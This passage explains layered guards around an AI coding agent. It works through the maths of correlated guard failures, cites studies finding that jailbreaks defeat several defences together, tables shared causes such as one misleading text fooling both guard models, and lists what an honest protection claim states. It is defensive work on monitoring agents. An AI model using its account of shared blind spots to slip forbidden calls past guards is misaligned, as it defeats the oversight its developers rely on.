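If two guards each miss 5% of forbidden calls and their failures are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Now suppose that 10% of each guard's failures are shared, so that whatever causes one to miss a call causes the other to miss it too. With miss rate *m* and shared fraction *β*, the two together miss about

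*βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)² = 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%.

Suppose two guards each miss 5% of forbidden calls, and 10% of each guard's misses come from failures they share. Out of 10,000 forbidden calls, about 70 get past both guards, compared with 25 if their failures were independent. Adding a third guard with the same shared failures lowers the combined miss rate only to 0.51%, and no number of further guards can bring it below 0.5%. Halving the shared fraction to 5% would help slightly more than adding the third guard, because two guards would then miss 0.48%.

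Ten per cent may be optimistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an experiment with seven defences around one model, in which failures were correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no association and 1 means that both always fail together. For two guards with the same miss rate and a correlation of *φ*, the combined miss rate is

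*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*).

At a 5% miss rate, the measured correlations would give a combined miss rate of 1.7% to 3.8%. The 10% example has a correlation of only about 0.1 and a combined miss rate of 0.7%. The experiment used deliberate jailbreaks, so accidents may produce weaker correlations. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* also found correlated failures between pairs of model judges.

Two guards that share no components can still fail on the same call, because some calls are hard for any guard. Suppose half of all calls are easy and half are hard, and each guard misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones. Each guard then misses 5% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss (0.01² + 0.09²)/2 = 0.41% of calls, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent across all calls. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% of the association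 among the defences it tested to how hard each harmful behaviour was to draw out of the unprotected model, and leaves the cause of the rest open.

A developer can find the causes of other shared failures by listing what the guards depend on. The rebuilt guard makes some of these causes visible.

| Shared cause | What goes wrong | Result with the rebuilt guard |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | One misleading text gets an "allow" from both guards | The call still runs |
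| Same parser | An update renames the reply field, so neither verdict is readable | Both return `ERROR` and the agent stops |
| Same configuration | One wrong setting gives both guards the wrong project folder | The call still runs |
| Same outage | Neither guard model can answer | Both return `ERROR` and the agent stops |

For the two causes that still let the call run, the developer needs guards that work differently from one another and have separate settings. A folder rule, a guard model and a restricted user account will probably share fewer failures than three prompts to the same model, but the developer would have to test the combination to confirm this.

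### Limits of the rebuilt guard

A permit proves that a check ran, but the result may still have been wrong. If the guard model misses 5% of forbidden calls, the rebuilt system signs a valid permit for each missed call. The log will then look better than before because every wrong approval has a signature, and an auditor who only matches actions to permits will find no problem.

Strict rules also block useful work. If the developer wants the agent to clear out the downloads folder, a restricted account prevents it, and someone has to grant access or do the job by hand. Some actions need to remain possible while the guard is down, such as a robot's emergency actions in *AuthGuard-R*.

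If a guard interrupts people too often, they may switch it off. A strict guard that stops 99% of forbidden calls, but that the developer disables for one working hour in five, would stop 0.8 × 0.99 = 79% overall. A milder guard that stops 90% and stays on would protect the photographs better. Tallam and Miller suggest varying the rules with the risk. An agent could read ordinary data after a basic check, ask for a light confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and require stronger approval for anything irreversible. The coding agent could replace most deletions with moves to a recoverable trash folder, which would reduce both the damage from a wrong approval and the number of interruptions.

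### What an honest claim of protection should state

A user who is told only that the agent has a guard learns almost nothing about what it would stop. A useful claim includes four facts, shown here for the coding agent.

- **Paths covered:** The guard checks every call to the harness's file tools and every shell command before it starts. The agent's user account can't write outside the project.
- **Behaviour on error:** A timeout, an unreadable reply or a missing policy blocks the call and alerts the developer.
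- **Last successful probe:** At 14:05 today, the guard denied a known-bad probe on each covered route, under the normal settings.
- **Known exclusions:** The guard doesn't check what a program does after it starts, or changes made inside outside services. The guard model missed 5% of forbidden calls in its last test, which didn't include attacks adapted to it.
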